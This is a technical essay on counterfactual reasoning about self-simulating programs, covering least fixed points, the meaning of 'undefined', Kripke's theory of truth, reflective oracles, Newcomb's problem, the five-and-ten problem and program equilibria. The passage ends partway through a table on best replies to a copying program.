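Whether ⟨α⟩β holds for a given machine and tape is undecidable whenever α and β can be true together. Ibeling and Icard derive this from a general theorem about properties of computable functions, but it also follows directly from the halting problem. For any program p, we can build a machine that runs p on squares that neither α nor β mentions and, if p halts, writes values that make β true and stops. Under α, this machine halts with β true if and only if p halts, so a method that decided ⟨α⟩β would also decide whether p halts. If α and β conflict,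 ⟨α⟩β is always false, because α always holds on the tape.

If the altered machine is deterministic and halts with β true, the run confirms ⟨α⟩β. If it halts with β false, the run refutes [α]β. While it keeps running, an observer can neither refute ⟨α⟩β nor confirm [α]β by waiting.

It is easier to determine whether some machine makes a given formula built from such conditionals true. Ibeling and Icard show that this problem is NP-complete, so it is decidable and as hard as satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic. Their proof builds a machine with a separate branch for each intervention that the formula mentions. In each branch, the machine either writes the required result or enters an endless loop.

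To pick the right branch, the machine must detect whether someone is intervening on it, so it tries to flip each variable. If the value doesn't change, an intervention is holding it in place. If it does change, the machine flips it back.

The same trick defeats the result that overriding a variable with its own value changes nothing. Consider a machine that starts with X and Y at 0 and has three instructions:

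1. Set X to 0.
2. If X is 1, set Y to 1.
3. Set X to 1.

As written, the machine ends with X = 1 and Y = 0. Under do(X = 1), it ignores instruction 1, so X is 1 at instruction 2 and Y becomes 1. The override leaves X's final value the same but changes Y. If instruction 2 started an endless loop instead of setting Y to 1, the machine would halt without the override and run forever with it.

The derivation above is correct for programs whose answers are functions of other programs' answers. But this machine's result depends on whether an attempt to write succeeded, which no equation between the final values of X and Y expresses.

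### Alf's two neighbours

A program's behaviour under intervention can differ from what the equations imply even if the program never tests for interventions. Icard gives an example in *From Programs to Causal Models*. If Alf were in trouble, his neighbours Bea and Cam would both like to help, but neither wants to go if the other is already going. On hearing that Alf is in trouble, each looks once to see whether the other is on the way. If not, each gets ready and goes, without looking again.

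The program has five variables, all 0 at the start, and four instructions:

1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam is not going, Bea plans to go.
2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea is not going, Cam plans to go.
3. Bea goes if she plans to.
4. Cam goes if he plans to.

| Intervention | Bea plans | Cam plans | Bea goes | Cam goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alf is in trouble | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alf is in trouble and Bea goes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

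In the first row, neither neighbour is on the way when the other looks, so both go. In the second row, the intervention fixes "Bea goes" at 1 from the start, so Cam sees her going at instruction 2 and stays at home. Therefore, if Alf were in trouble, both neighbours would go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go.

This violates a principle called composition, or cautious monotonicity. If B and C would both be true given A, then C would be true given A and B together. Composition holds for Judea Pearl's causal equations and for the philosophical theories that evaluate a counterfactual at the most similar possible worlds. Icard argues that none of these accounts can make both conditionals about Alf true unless the speaker adds information about time.

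If the four instructions are treated as equations, then with Alf in trouble they reduce to "Bea goes if and only if Cam does not" and "Cam goes if and only if Bea does not". Two assignments of 0 and 1 satisfy these equations, and exactly one neighbour goes in each. The program's result, in which both go, is not a solution. The least solution leaves both undefined, as it would for two programs that each ran the other and returned the opposite answer. If "Bea goes" is then set to 1, the equations again give the same result as the program, which is that Cam stays at home.

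The disagreement arises because "Bea goes" is 0 when Cam looks and 1 a moment later, but the equations give it only one value. Separate variables for Bea's whereabouts at the two times would remove the conflict. Ibeling and Icard concede this, but they think it too strict to require explicit times in every model, because often nobody knows the order of a model's internal steps. Their example is a program that generates images. Asked for a cityscape, it might produce clouds and blue sky, but asked for a cityscape with a blue sky, it might produce no clouds.

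That reply has less force for self-simulating programs. A caller that runs another program either receives its answer or keeps waiting. It never receives a provisional 0 that later becomes a 1, so the ambiguity about when Bea is going does not arise. For least solutions, composition follows from the derivation above. If do(x = a) gives y the value b, then also overriding y with b changes nothing, because y already has that value.

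But this form of composition needs b to be a definite value that the system produces. It fails even for the copying pair if conditionals can be vacuously true. As written, the pair never halts, so "x would be C and y would be D" counts as true. Composition would then imply that y is D under do(x = C), but the least solution there is (C, C). Reading the conditionals as ⟨α⟩β avoids this by making the first claim false.

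### When running and solving agree

The two approaches also differ on what a loop does under an override. A referee machine could run A, write the answer in square X, run B, and write the answer in square Y. For the copying pair, this machine never halts even when X is held at C, because it still starts by running A and the nested runs never read square X. The equations give (C, C) because in them the override replaces A wherever B calls it.

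A machine that looks up X before running A, and runs A only if the square is blank, gets the same result as the equations. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, use a lookup like this to prove that, under certain restrictions, programs and systems of equations support exactly the same conditionals. They allow infinitely many variables, so a run may go on forever and still count as having a solution, provided that every variable eventually receives a value. Their machines write each variable at most once. Three further conditions apply:

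- The program has a solution under every intervention that a computer can carry out.
- Holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing.
- A computable function assigns each variable a whole number as its time, and a variable can influence only variables with later times.

Every program of this kind has an equivalent system of equations, and every such system has an equivalent program. The program built from a system of equations works through the variables one by one. If a variable's square is blank, the program computes its equation and, whenever it needs another variable with an earlier time, computes that one first. The recursion ends because times are whole numbers and can't decrease forever, and the variables with the earliest time are the base case. Conversely, a variable's equation is found by running the program with all other variables held fixed and noting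 what it writes.

Composition, F and D all hold for this class. The copying pair is not in the class, because each program's answer influences the other's and no assignment of times fits. It also has no solution as written. The version of B that simulates itself if A defects fails the first condition, because it has no answer under one intervention. The theorem therefore covers well-behaved recursion but not the loops discussed here.

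Ibeling and Icard briefly consider a wider class of programs that "crash" under some interventions, meaning that they have no solution. In this paper, [α]β requires a solution to exist, so a crash makes every conditional false. In their 2018 paper, an endless run made every conditional true. With the new definition, contradictory conditionals can no longer both hold, but [α]β and [α](not β) can both be false. Every system of equations that may lack values has an equivalent program in the wider class, but some of these programs have no equivalent system. They left the axioms for this class to future work.

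### Conditionals with probabilities

*Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) extends the logic to machines that also read an endless tape of random bits. Once the bits are fixed, the machine is deterministic, and each conditional is true or false. The probability of a conditional is the probability of drawing a sequence of bits that makes it true. Ibeling takes ⟨α⟩β, which requires halting, as basic and defines [α]β from it.

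The choice matters for programs that halt only some of the time. Against an opponent that never returns anything, the ε-grounded copying program with ε = 0.01 has the pair (0.01, 0). With no intervention, these are the probabilities that it halts and cooperates and that it halts and defects. The version with square brackets gives "it cooperates" probability 1, since no halting run ends in defection, and "it defects" probability 0.99. These add up to 1.99 because both count the 99% of runs that never halt.

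Axiom D has a probabilistic counterpart. A program that reads random bits until it finds a 1 runs forever if every bit is 0, so D fails for that one sequence, which has probability 0. Ibeling proves that a machine that halts with probability 1 under every intervention satisfies the laws for machines that always halt, except on a set of sequences with probability 0. Deciding whether some probabilistic machine satisfies a given set of claims about these probabilities is again NP-complete.

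Icard thinks it is too restrictive to admit only machines that halt with probability 1, though doing so would be simpler. He describes a race in which a tortoise starts one unit ahead of a hare and moves one unit per step. The hare stays put with probability 3/4 and otherwise jumps between one and seven units, each equally likely, so it also averages one unit per step. The simulation stops when the hare catches up, which happens with probability 1. If the tortoise moved even slightly faster, the hare would have a positive probability of never catching up, although in practice nobody could tell the two simulations apart.

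## Whether undefined should count as a solution

When Omega predicts by running its own code, overriding the agent's action does not remove the loop p = p, so a decision counterfactual has a result only once someone specifies p. The least solution makes p undefined (⊥), and part of the dispute is about what ⊥ stands for. A critic may grant that the machine would run forever and still deny that "undefined" solves the equation, since it gives the agent nothing to look up in a payoff table.

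### Three readings of ⊥

On one reading, ⊥ means that no information has arrived yet. It has this meaning in the approximants of factorial, where a later approximant can fill in a value that an earlier one left undefined. A commenter on the online post *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* applies a similar idea to decision theory, suggesting that counterfactual worlds may settle the facts to different extents and may form the points of a domain.

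On another reading, ⊥ means that the machine actually runs forever. Plotkin's adequacy theorem supports this reading, since a PCF program denotes ⊥ exactly when its evaluation never ends. Running forever is then a fact about the program, just as returning C is, and a game's rules can assign it a payoff.

Logicians have also treated ⊥ as a third value beside true and false, with its own rows in the tables for "and", "or" and "not". The first entry in *Artificial Intelligence Memos* (1980), a catalogue of Stanford reports, is John McCarthy's "Predicate Calculus with 'Undefined' as a Truth-value". If ⊥ is a value, one checks that it satisfies x = not x by looking up "not ⊥" in the table and finding ⊥, as one would look up any other value. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), the philosopher Saul Kripke uses tables of this kind but says that "undefined" is not an extra truth value, any more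 than the symbol for a calculation without a result is an extra number.

A program can receive C or D and choose its next step accordingly, but it can't receive ⊥ and act on it. If ⊥ were a value like the others, "return D if the simulation's result is ⊥" would be an ordinary instruction, but that instruction breaks monotonicity.

The readings can also give different results for a program such as "if the simulation cooperates then C else C" when its simulation is undefined. If ⊥ means missing information, one may reason that the simulation's answer must be C or D, and that the program returns C in both cases. Van Fraassen's supervaluations, which Kripke discusses as an alternative to his own tables, work this way, in that a compound sentence is true if it would be true however one filled the gaps in its parts. But if ⊥ means that the simulation runs forever, there is no answer to fill in,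 and an ordinary conditional never finishes evaluating its test, so the program never returns.

For self-simulating programs, ⊥ means missing information in an approximant and that the machine never halts in the least solution. With the second meaning, ⊥ satisfies both x = x and x = not x, because the program and its simulation both run forever.

### Reasons to count it

If ⊥ counts as an answer, a set of monotone equations always has a solution. Suppose a machine runs a program that returns C at once, along with ten separate pairs of programs in which each program simulates its partner and returns the partner's answer. Each pair has two definite solutions, so the whole system has 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If we add one program that simulates itself and returns the opposite answer, the system has no definite solution, even though the new program doesn't interact with the others and the constant program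 still returns C. But the system does have a least solution, which gives C to the constant program and ⊥ to the twenty-one programs that loop.

The least solution is also unique, since two least solutions would each lie below the other and so be equal. An agent comparing its actions therefore gets one outcome for each action and needs no further rule to choose among the 1,024 solutions.

Existence and uniqueness alone are weak reasons to count undefined as a solution, because arbitrary conventions can provide them too. One could stipulate that every program without exactly one definite solution returns D, but this would wrongly imply that two copying programs return D. The better reason is that a pure simulator computes the least solution, by Plotkin's theorem and Odifreddi's induction.

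This reason still applies after an override. Replacing the equation for A with x = D has the same effect as replacing A, wherever another program calls it, with a program that returns D. The result is an ordinary set of programs that someone could run. If one of them would run forever, the counterfactual should include that, just as it should include the million dollars in Omega's box. The argument applies only to pure simulators, because programs that compare texts or search for proofs can reach other solutions.

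### Copying and reversing get the same value

The equation x = x has two definite solutions, while x = not x has none. The least solution of both is ⊥, which hides this difference. A reader who sees only the least solutions can't tell that two programs that copy each other could cooperate without violating their equations.

However, the two programs behave alike when run. Their equations differ only in their other solutions. A theorist can use the least solution to predict what a program does when run, and the full set of solutions to classify its equation. Kripke uses both the least solution and the full set for sentences about truth.

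The sentence "this sentence is true" corresponds to x = x, because one can consistently call it either true or false. The Liar, "this sentence is false", corresponds to x = not x. The copying pair corresponds to two sentences that each call the other true. Kripke asks which of these sentences have a truth value.

Kripke imagines someone learning the word "true", who may call a sentence true exactly when they may assert the sentence itself. Having asserted that snow is white, the learner can call "snow is white" true. If the *New York Daily News* of October 7, 1971 printed that sentence, the learner can also assert "some sentence printed in the *Daily News* that day is true", and then call that sentence true too. Each round settles more sentences without changing any that were already settled.

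Kripke represents the word "true" by two sets of sentences, those it applies to and those it does not. Both sets start empty, and each stage evaluates every sentence using the sets from the stage before. His table for "or" is the parallel-or table, so "A or B" is true if A is, even if B has no value. This makes the process monotone. After all the finite stages, he pools their results and continues. Since the set of all sentences is fixed, the process must stop adding sentences at some stage, and the two sets at that stage are the smallest fixed point.

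Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value in the smallest fixed point, and ungrounded otherwise. "This sentence is true" and the Liar are both ungrounded, just as x = x and x = not x both have the least solution ⊥. He calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. The Liar is paradoxical, but "this sentence is true" is not, because it is true in some fixed points and false in others.

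Whether a sentence is grounded can depend on facts outside it. Suppose Jones's only assertion about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Nixon's other assertions about it are half true and half false. If Jones is right, Nixon's assertion about him is true, so most of Nixon's assertions are not false and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, that assertion is false, so most of Nixon's assertions are false and Jones is right. If Nixon had made different assertions, Jones's sentence could have been simply true or false. Kripke concludes that no test of a sentence's form or meaning can separate the bad cases from the good ones. Similarly, the copying program halts against an unconditional cooperator but runs forever against its copy.

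The most important difference between Kripke's construction and a program is that the construction is not a computation. For the language of arithmetic, it ends only at the first nonrecursive ordinal, a stage later than any that a computable ordering of the whole numbers can represent. No machine can run it, so it has no counterpart to a program's actual run. Kripke thinks the smallest fixed point is probably the most natural model of the ordinary concept of truth, but he makes no firm recommendation. He isn't even sure that there is a fact about which fixed point a natural language uses, whereas there is such a fact for pure simulators.

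Kripke also concedes that although the process never makes the Liar true, a speaker of his language can't state that it is not true. Only someone describing the process from outside can. "The ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", he writes, meaning Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages, in which each language can describe truth only for the one below. One remedy is to wait until the fixed point is complete and then declare "true" false of every sentence left without a value. Tournament organisers do the same when they count a failure to halt as defection. In both cases the verdict comes from a rule applied afterwards, not from the process itself.

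### Definite solutions that agents might prefer

If two programs copy each other, mutual cooperation is a solution, but the least solution leaves both actions undefined. Choosing the least solution may seem perverse in a theory meant for agents who want high payoffs.

But neither program reads the payoff table, so a rule that selected the best solution would attribute to the programs a choice that their code doesn't make. The rule would also fail whenever the players disagree about which solution is best. Suppose players 1 and 2 received 3 and 1 if both programs return C, and 1 and 3 if both return D. Player 1 would prefer the first solution and player 2 the second, and nothing in the equations distinguishes the two. Players who want mutual cooperation can submit programs that reach it by comparing texts, searching for proofs or cooperating outright with a small probability.

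A more modest proposal accepts a definite answer only where the equations leave no choice. Zohar Manna had argued for least solutions in *Fixpoint Approach to the Theory of Computation*, and in 1975 he and Adi Shamir proposed this alternative. Charguéraud's *The Optimal Fixed Point Combinator* explains that Manna and Shamir call a fixed point generally consistent if it agrees with every other fixed point wherever both are defined. The optimal fixed point is the generally consistent one defined on the most inputs, and they proved that there is always exactly one.

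For x = x, the solutions C and D conflict, so neither is generally consistent and the optimal fixed point is ⊥. The program that waits for its simulation and then returns C has two solutions, ⊥ and C. They don't conflict, so its optimal fixed point is C.

| Program | Least solution | Optimal fixed point | Solutions among C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the simulation's answer: x = x | ⊥ | ⊥ | C, D |
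| Returns the opposite answer: x = not x | ⊥ | ⊥ | none |
| Waits for the simulation, then returns C | ⊥ | C | C |
| Returns C without waiting | C | C | C |

Kripke reached the same idea independently. His example, which corresponds to the third row of the table, is the sentence "either this sentence or its negation is true". The sentence is ungrounded, but some fixed points make it true. None make it false, because its negation would then be true, which would make the sentence itself true. He calls a fixed point intrinsic if it conflicts with no other, and singles out the largest intrinsic one because it "makes no arbitrary choices".

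The optimal fixed point also matches the output of some programs that search for proofs. For two programs that search without limit for a proof of cooperation, it is (C, C), which they return. Two altered copying programs with the same equations never reach (C, C).

No machine can find the optimal fixed point in general, however. Charguéraud gives the definition f(x) = f(x) − f(x). Any number minus itself is 0, so the optimal fixed point is 0 everywhere, but a program that followed the definition would never halt. This equation is easy to solve, but others are as hard as the halting problem. Suppose all programs are numbered, and let f(n, k) be 1 if program n halts within k steps, and 2 × f(n, k + 1) otherwise. If program n halts at step 3, then f(n, 3) = 1, f(n, 2) = 2, f(n, 1) = 4 and f(n, 0) = 8. If it never halts, f(n, 0) must be divisible by every power of 2, and 0 is the only whole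 number that is. The optimal fixed point is therefore 0 at (n, 0) exactly when program n never halts. The least solution is undefined there, and a machine following the definition would run forever.

Charguéraud suspects that this is why the optimal fixed point has had little influence on the theory of programs. He recommends it for circular definitions in logic, which do not need to be executed.

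It also behaves badly under an override. Let X be a program that loops forever, and let Y follow two instructions:

- Run a copy of Y. If it returns C, return C.
- If it returns D, run X, and return D once X has finished.

As written, X never finishes, so Y's equation has the solutions ⊥ and C, and the optimal fixed point gives Y the value C. Under do(X = C), the second instruction can finish, so D also becomes a solution for Y. Because C and D conflict, the optimal fixed point now gives Y the value ⊥. This can't happen with least solutions, where overriding an undefined variable never removes another program's existing value.

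A theorist could also select a solution by choosing where to start. Kleene's method starts from ⊥ and reaches only the least fixed point. *The convergence of functions to fixedpoints of recursive definitions* (Manna and Shamir, 1977) describes a method that can start from any function and always converges to a fixed point close to it. But for x = x, C and D are both fixed points, so the starting guess would determine the answer. For x = not x, any starting point must lead to ⊥, because ⊥ is the only fixed point.

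### Nobody can watch a program run forever

Watching a program run can refute the claim that its value is ⊥ but normally can't confirm it. One might object that a value no experiment could confirm is a poor solution.

Many ordinary claims about numbers have the same status. Nobody can check every pair of even numbers, yet a short proof shows that their sum is always even. A short proof likewise shows that two copying programs never return. Sometimes observation is enough, because a deterministic machine that returns to the same state, as Plotkin's rewriting of x = x does, must repeat the same steps forever. No method settles every case, which limits what people can know about ⊥, but each program still either halts or does not.

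The objection has more force against an agent inside the system. An outside theorist can prove that a simulation never ends, but an agent that relies on the simulation's output to learn this will wait forever. Suppose a programmer gives the copying program a loop detector that returns D when it finds a repeated state. Two such programs might then return (D, D), but that doesn't show that the original pair returned D, because the new programs are different and examine the state of a run as well as its answer.

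### Other orders, other least solutions

The word "least" depends on an order, and the information order is not the only candidate. Suppose the only values are false and true, with false below true. Then x = x has two solutions, and the least one is false. If false stands for defect and true for cooperate, this rule makes two programs that copy each other defect, while reversing the order makes them cooperate.

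Researchers often use such orders. Kuncak and Leino (2003), in *On computing the fixpoint of a set of boolean equations*, note that many problems in program analysis involve a least or a greatest fixed point. Which one is right depends on the question. Suppose two harmless lines of code lead only to each other, and no other line leads to them. An analyst who wants to find which lines a program can reach needs the least solution, because the two lines shouldn't count as reachable merely through each other. An analyst who calls a line safe if it does no harm and leads only to safe lines needs the greatest solution, which counts both lines as safe. Both questions lead to the equations x = y and y = x. Both solutions exist by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which Rustenholz, López-García and colleagues (2024), in *An Order Theory Framework of Recurrence Equations for Static Cost Analysis*, state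 for any monotone function on a complete lattice.

The order with D below C does not suit programs that can reverse an answer, because "not" is not monotone in it. C lies above D, but "not C" lies below "not D". The equation x = not x then has no solution at all. Logic programmers met the same difficulty when they allowed rules with negated conditions. Ésik and Rondogiannis (2018), in *A Fixed Point Theorem for Non-Monotonic Functions*, describe a repair that uses infinitely many truth values:

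F₀ < F₁ < F₂ < … < 0 < … < T₂ < T₁ < T₀

F₀ and T₀ are ordinary falsehood and truth, and the value 0 in the middle means undefined. Each negation swaps the two sides and moves a value one step closer to the middle. In one example, r is false, q holds if r does not, and p holds if q does not, so r is F₀, q is T₁ and p is F₂. A further statement s holds if p does, or if s itself does not. The value of s must be the larger of F₂ and "not s", and only 0 satisfies this, so s, which depends on its own negation, is still undefined. A statement whose only rule is that it holds if it holds comes out false. The system therefore treats copying and reversing differently, but it does so by favouring "false" over "true".

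In *More fixpoints, denotationally!*, unpublished notes that he calls work in progress, Breitner (2023) shows how to make a running program return "false" for x = x. He extends Haskell, a language that evaluates expressions only when it needs them, with a new type of boolean whose values can be defined in terms of themselves. The program builds a formula from "and", "or" and ordinary booleans without waiting for x. A solver finds the least solution, with false below true, only when the programmer asks for the value.

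Breitner could not use this order as the domain for the new type. False would then lie below true, but the ordinary booleans true and false are not comparable, so converting to them would not be monotone. Keeping the formulas restores monotonicity but not continuity. For example, if id returns its argument unchanged, the approximants of x = id(x) are ⊥, id(⊥), id(id(⊥)) and so on. Each solves to ⊥, but their limit, the endless formula id(id(id(…))), solves to false. No finite amount of unfolding produces false, so the solver must recognise the whole formula as a loop. The implementation can do this only if the definition forms a cycle in memory. If the programmer passes the same recursion through a function call, no cycle forms and the program does not return, even though the first version of Breitner's semantics gives it the value false.

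What the programs do determines which order to use. The answer "false" suits a solver that inspects the definition. For a program that waits for its simulation, the order must place "undefined" below every answer, because a finite run either has no result yet or has returned an answer. That order also treats C and D alike, so renaming the actions can't change who cooperates.

### Reflective oracles

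A different approach removes ⊥ by letting programs answer at random. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A question consists of a program and a number p between 0 and 1. The oracle must answer yes if the program returns C with probability above p, and no if it returns D with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer either way, or at random.

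A copying program can use the oracle instead of a simulation. It draws p uniformly at random between 0 and 1, asks the oracle about its opponent with p as the threshold, and returns C on yes and D on no. If the opponent always halts and cooperates with probability q, the answer is yes with probability q, so the program copies the opponent's behaviour with a single question and no chain of simulations. If the opponent loops forever, neither of the two conditions that determine the oracle's answer holds, but the program still receives an answer.

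Such a program can also ask about its own copy. The reversing program, which returns D on yes and C on no, then has the equation q = 1 − q, so it cooperates with probability 1/2. The equation x = not x, which had no definite solution, now has exactly one randomised solution. Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem guarantees that some oracle answers consistently for all programs at once. For finitely many programs that always halt, finding such answers is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

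No program can do what a reflective oracle does. Suppose a program G always halted, and output yes for every program that returns C and no for every program that returns D. Another program could run G on its own source code and return D if G outputs yes and C if G outputs no, so G would be wrong about it. Adding randomness to G doesn't help, because the other program could estimate how often G outputs yes, then return D if yes is more likely and C if no is. A reflective oracle therefore describes idealised agents, and doesn't change what happens when two ordinary copying programs run.

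It also leaves x = x unsettled. The copying program's equation is q = q, which every probability satisfies, and different oracles give different answers. Adding a small probability of cooperating outright makes q = 1 the only solution, but then the programmer has chosen the outcome, as in the simulating version.

The equation q = q also relates probabilities, not actions. If the oracle uses q = 1/2 and two copying programs consult it separately, their actions differ half the time, violating x = y. Making the oracle repeat its answer whenever it receives the same question would create another problem. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who could ask the opponent's question and receive the same answer would know the opponent's move and always win.

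The freedom to choose is most damaging in counterfactuals. Suppose Omega asks the oracle about Omega's own prediction, so that the equation for the prediction is q = q whatever the agent does. Under do(x = one box), one consistent oracle makes Omega predict both boxes, and the agent gets nothing. Under do(x = both), another makes Omega predict one box, and the agent gets $1,001,000. An agent that compared these two results would conclude that taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 more, although $1,000,000 of that difference comes from switching oracles between the two calculations. The least solution leaves Omega's prediction undefined in both cases.

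## Choosing an action when some counterfactuals never finish

An agent that compares its actions needs a payoff for each, and an undefined outcome has none. In Newcomb's problem, whether the agent has this difficulty depends on what it overrides and whether it waits to learn the prediction.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent

As before, x is the answer the agent's program returns and p is Omega's prediction, so p = x. Let m be the agent's action in front of the boxes. The agent does what its program returns, so m = x.

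The agent gets $1,000,000 if every run of its program is made to output "one box", and $1,000 if every run is made to output "both". The agent can compute these payoffs itself. It takes a program that describes the whole situation, including Omega, replaces every call to the agent's own program with the constant "one box", and runs the result. Then it does the same with "both". Neither run calls the agent's program, so both finish, and the agent returns "one box". When Omega runs the agent, it gets the same answer after finitely many steps.

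A comment under the post *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* describes the usual restriction on such agents. The universe may run the agent, but the agent can't simply run the universe, because that universe would run the agent again. Replacing the universe's calls to the agent avoids the regress, but only if the agent finds all of them. Soares and Fallenstein warn that a copy may be written in another programming language or in disguised code. If Omega runs a translated copy that the agent overlooks, that copy still runs in the altered universe. It then builds its own altered universe and overlooks the same translation, and so on, so the agent never returns anything.

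Causal decision theory overrides only the act, m, so do(m = one box) and do(m = both) leave p = x in place. Suppose the agent's program runs Omega to learn the prediction, works out both payoffs, and returns the better act:

| Prediction | Payoff for one box | Payoff for both | Program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | both |
| both | $0 | $1,000 | both |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

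This program can only answer "both", but it waits for the prediction first. Omega runs the agent, which runs Omega, and the least solution is ⊥ for the agent and for Omega. The agent never chooses and Omega never prepares the boxes. Overriding m doesn't help, because m does not occur in the equations for x and p.

The program can reason by dominance, comparing the acts without waiting to learn the prediction. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so the program can return "both" immediately. Omega's simulation then finishes too, the opaque box stays empty, and the agent receives $1,000. A program that waits for the prediction follows the same decision theory and would give the same answer if it halted, but it never does.

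### An agent that tries to outguess Omega

*Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) describes an agent that wants the full $1,001,000. The agent takes both boxes if it predicts that the opaque box is full, and only the opaque box if it predicts that the box is empty. If the agent learns the prediction by running Omega, its equation is x = not x, with "one box" and "both" in place of C and D. This equation has no definite solution, so the agent runs forever.

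The post then adds a clause to take only the opaque box if this procedure doesn't halt. No monotone function does this, because it would have to map ⊥ to "one box" and a prediction of "one box" to "both". A commenter objects that no method can always recognise an infinite loop, although a timeout can approximate such a method. The commenter also objects that the clause assumes a way to find the best fallback.

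With a step limit, the repaired agent receives $1,000,000. When Omega runs it, the agent times out and falls back on taking one box, so Omega fills the opaque box. The agent later times out in the same way and takes that box. This payoff depends on the fallback, and the same program would receive $1,000 if its fallback were to take both boxes.

Another commenter suggests a version in which both parties search for proofs. The agent takes both boxes if it finds a proof that the opaque box is full, and otherwise takes only that box. Omega fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The commenter tentatively concludes that neither finds a proof. This is correct for unlimited searches:

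1. Suppose Omega finds its proof and fills the box. A record of Omega's finished run then proves that the box is full.
2. The agent's search eventually reaches this proof, so the agent takes both boxes.
3. Omega has therefore proved something false, which is impossible if its axioms are true.

So Omega leaves the box empty. The agent finds no proof that it is full, takes only that box, and receives nothing. Stronger axioms, which the commenter suggests might let Omega succeed, don't help because the argument assumes only that Omega's axioms are true.

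### The $5 branch that never halts

In a simpler example, an agent chooses between $5 and $10. A payoff program pays $10 if the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5, the program runs a copy of itself on the same choice and pays whatever the copy pays. Under do(take $5), the payoff u therefore satisfies the equation u = u, whose least solution is ⊥.

In Ibeling and Icard's logic, an endless run under α makes [α]β true for any β, whereas the dual ⟨α⟩β needs a halting run.

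| Claim | Square brackets | Dual |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent took $5, it would receive $5 | true | false |
| If the agent took $5, it would receive $100 | true | false |
| If the agent took $10, it would receive $10 | true | true |
| If the agent took $10, it would receive $100 | false | false |

Suppose an agent considers payoffs of $100, $10 and $5 in that order and takes the first action for which the conditional holds. With square brackets, it finds that taking the $5 would pay $100, so it takes the $5 and waits forever. With the dual, the only true claim is that taking the $10 pays $10, so it takes the $10.

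### The five-and-ten problem

Agents that reason by proof can make the same bad choice when every program halts. In the five-and-ten problem, the payoff program pays $5 for taking the $5 and $10 for taking the $10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it receives $5, and if it takes $10 it receives $0". The agent searches Peano Arithmetic for a proof of S, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. This agent takes the $5, even though its rule looks like a sensible precaution against a bad $10 option.

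1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then receives $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
3. S is therefore true if it has a proof. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.

The agent was not misled by a false statement. S is true, but only because the agent acts on it.

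Soares and Fallenstein describe a decision procedure that avoids this trap. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action a for which Peano Arithmetic proves "if the agent's program returns a, this outcome follows", and returns the first such action it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it first considers the $10 outcome. If it found a proof that taking the $5 pays $10, it would take the $5 and receive $5, making the proved statement false. A sound system has no such proof. It does have a proof that taking the $10 pays $10, so the procedure takes the $10. Unlike the agent that searches for S, which makes S true by acting on it, this procedure would make a misleading conditional false by acting on it.

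The protection works only when the procedure evaluates itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to a program that always returns Low in a game where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. Peano Arithmetic proves that this program never returns Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". The procedure may therefore name Med as the program's best action, even though High pays more.

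Some misleading conditionals remain even when the procedure evaluates itself. Soares and Fallenstein argue that Peano Arithmetic can never prove that the procedure will not take a given action, but a comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* shows that this is too strong for a closely related procedure. That procedure collects every provable conditional and takes the action whose conditional gives the best outcome. If it breaks ties in favour of the $10, Peano Arithmetic can prove that it will take the $10, and therefore also "if the agent takes $5, it receives $10". This conditional is harmless because the tie still goes to the $10. The commenter concludes that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no misleading conditionals.

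An older safeguard, the chicken rule, has the agent immediately take any action that it can prove it won't take. If the proof system is sound, no such proof can then exist. Another commenter finds the rule useful for agents that calculate the probability of each outcome given an action, since an action with probability zero would require dividing by zero.

An override also avoids the five-and-ten problem. Under do(take $10), the agent does take the $10, so the conditional can't be true merely because its condition is false. The payoff program pays $10, and both kinds of conditional give the correct payoff. The dual, which requires a halting run, handles endless branches, where the action happens but no payoff ever follows. It would not have helped the agent that searches for S, because every run in the five-and-ten problem halts.

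The dual still gives an endless branch no payoff. Suppose one action costs the agent $10 and the other never finishes. An agent that considers only actions with a definite payoff will pay the $10. Whether that is a mistake depends on what an endless run is worth, which someone has to decide.

### Payoffs for programs that do not halt

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) excludes programs that never halt by using a language with assignments, comparisons and conditionals but no loops. For richer languages, Tennenholtz would require each program to reach an action whatever the other players submit. If a program failed this requirement, its author would receive a payoff lower than any in the game, and the other players would receive one higher than any in the game. The copying program fails the requirement if the opponent may also submit a copying program, but would pass if the opponent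 could submit only programs that return an action without running any other program. Whether a program is admissible can therefore depend on which others are.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows every program and discounts payoffs for computing time. If a player's program takes t steps, its payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly below 1, perhaps 1 − 10⁻¹². A million steps then reduce the payoff by about a millionth. A player whose program never halts gets 0. If the opponent's program halts, the opponent gets the highest payoff its action could have earned against any reply, discounted for time.

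Cooper and colleagues, who leave payoffs undefined in such cases, look for a player's best reply only among programs with which everyone halts.

Under Fortnow's rule, one can work out the best reply to a copying program. Fortnow uses the same payoffs as in the table for the prisoner's dilemma, and his programs are deterministic. Ignoring the discount, the options are these:

| Reply | Reply returns | Copying program returns | Payoff to the reply |
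|---|---|---|---|
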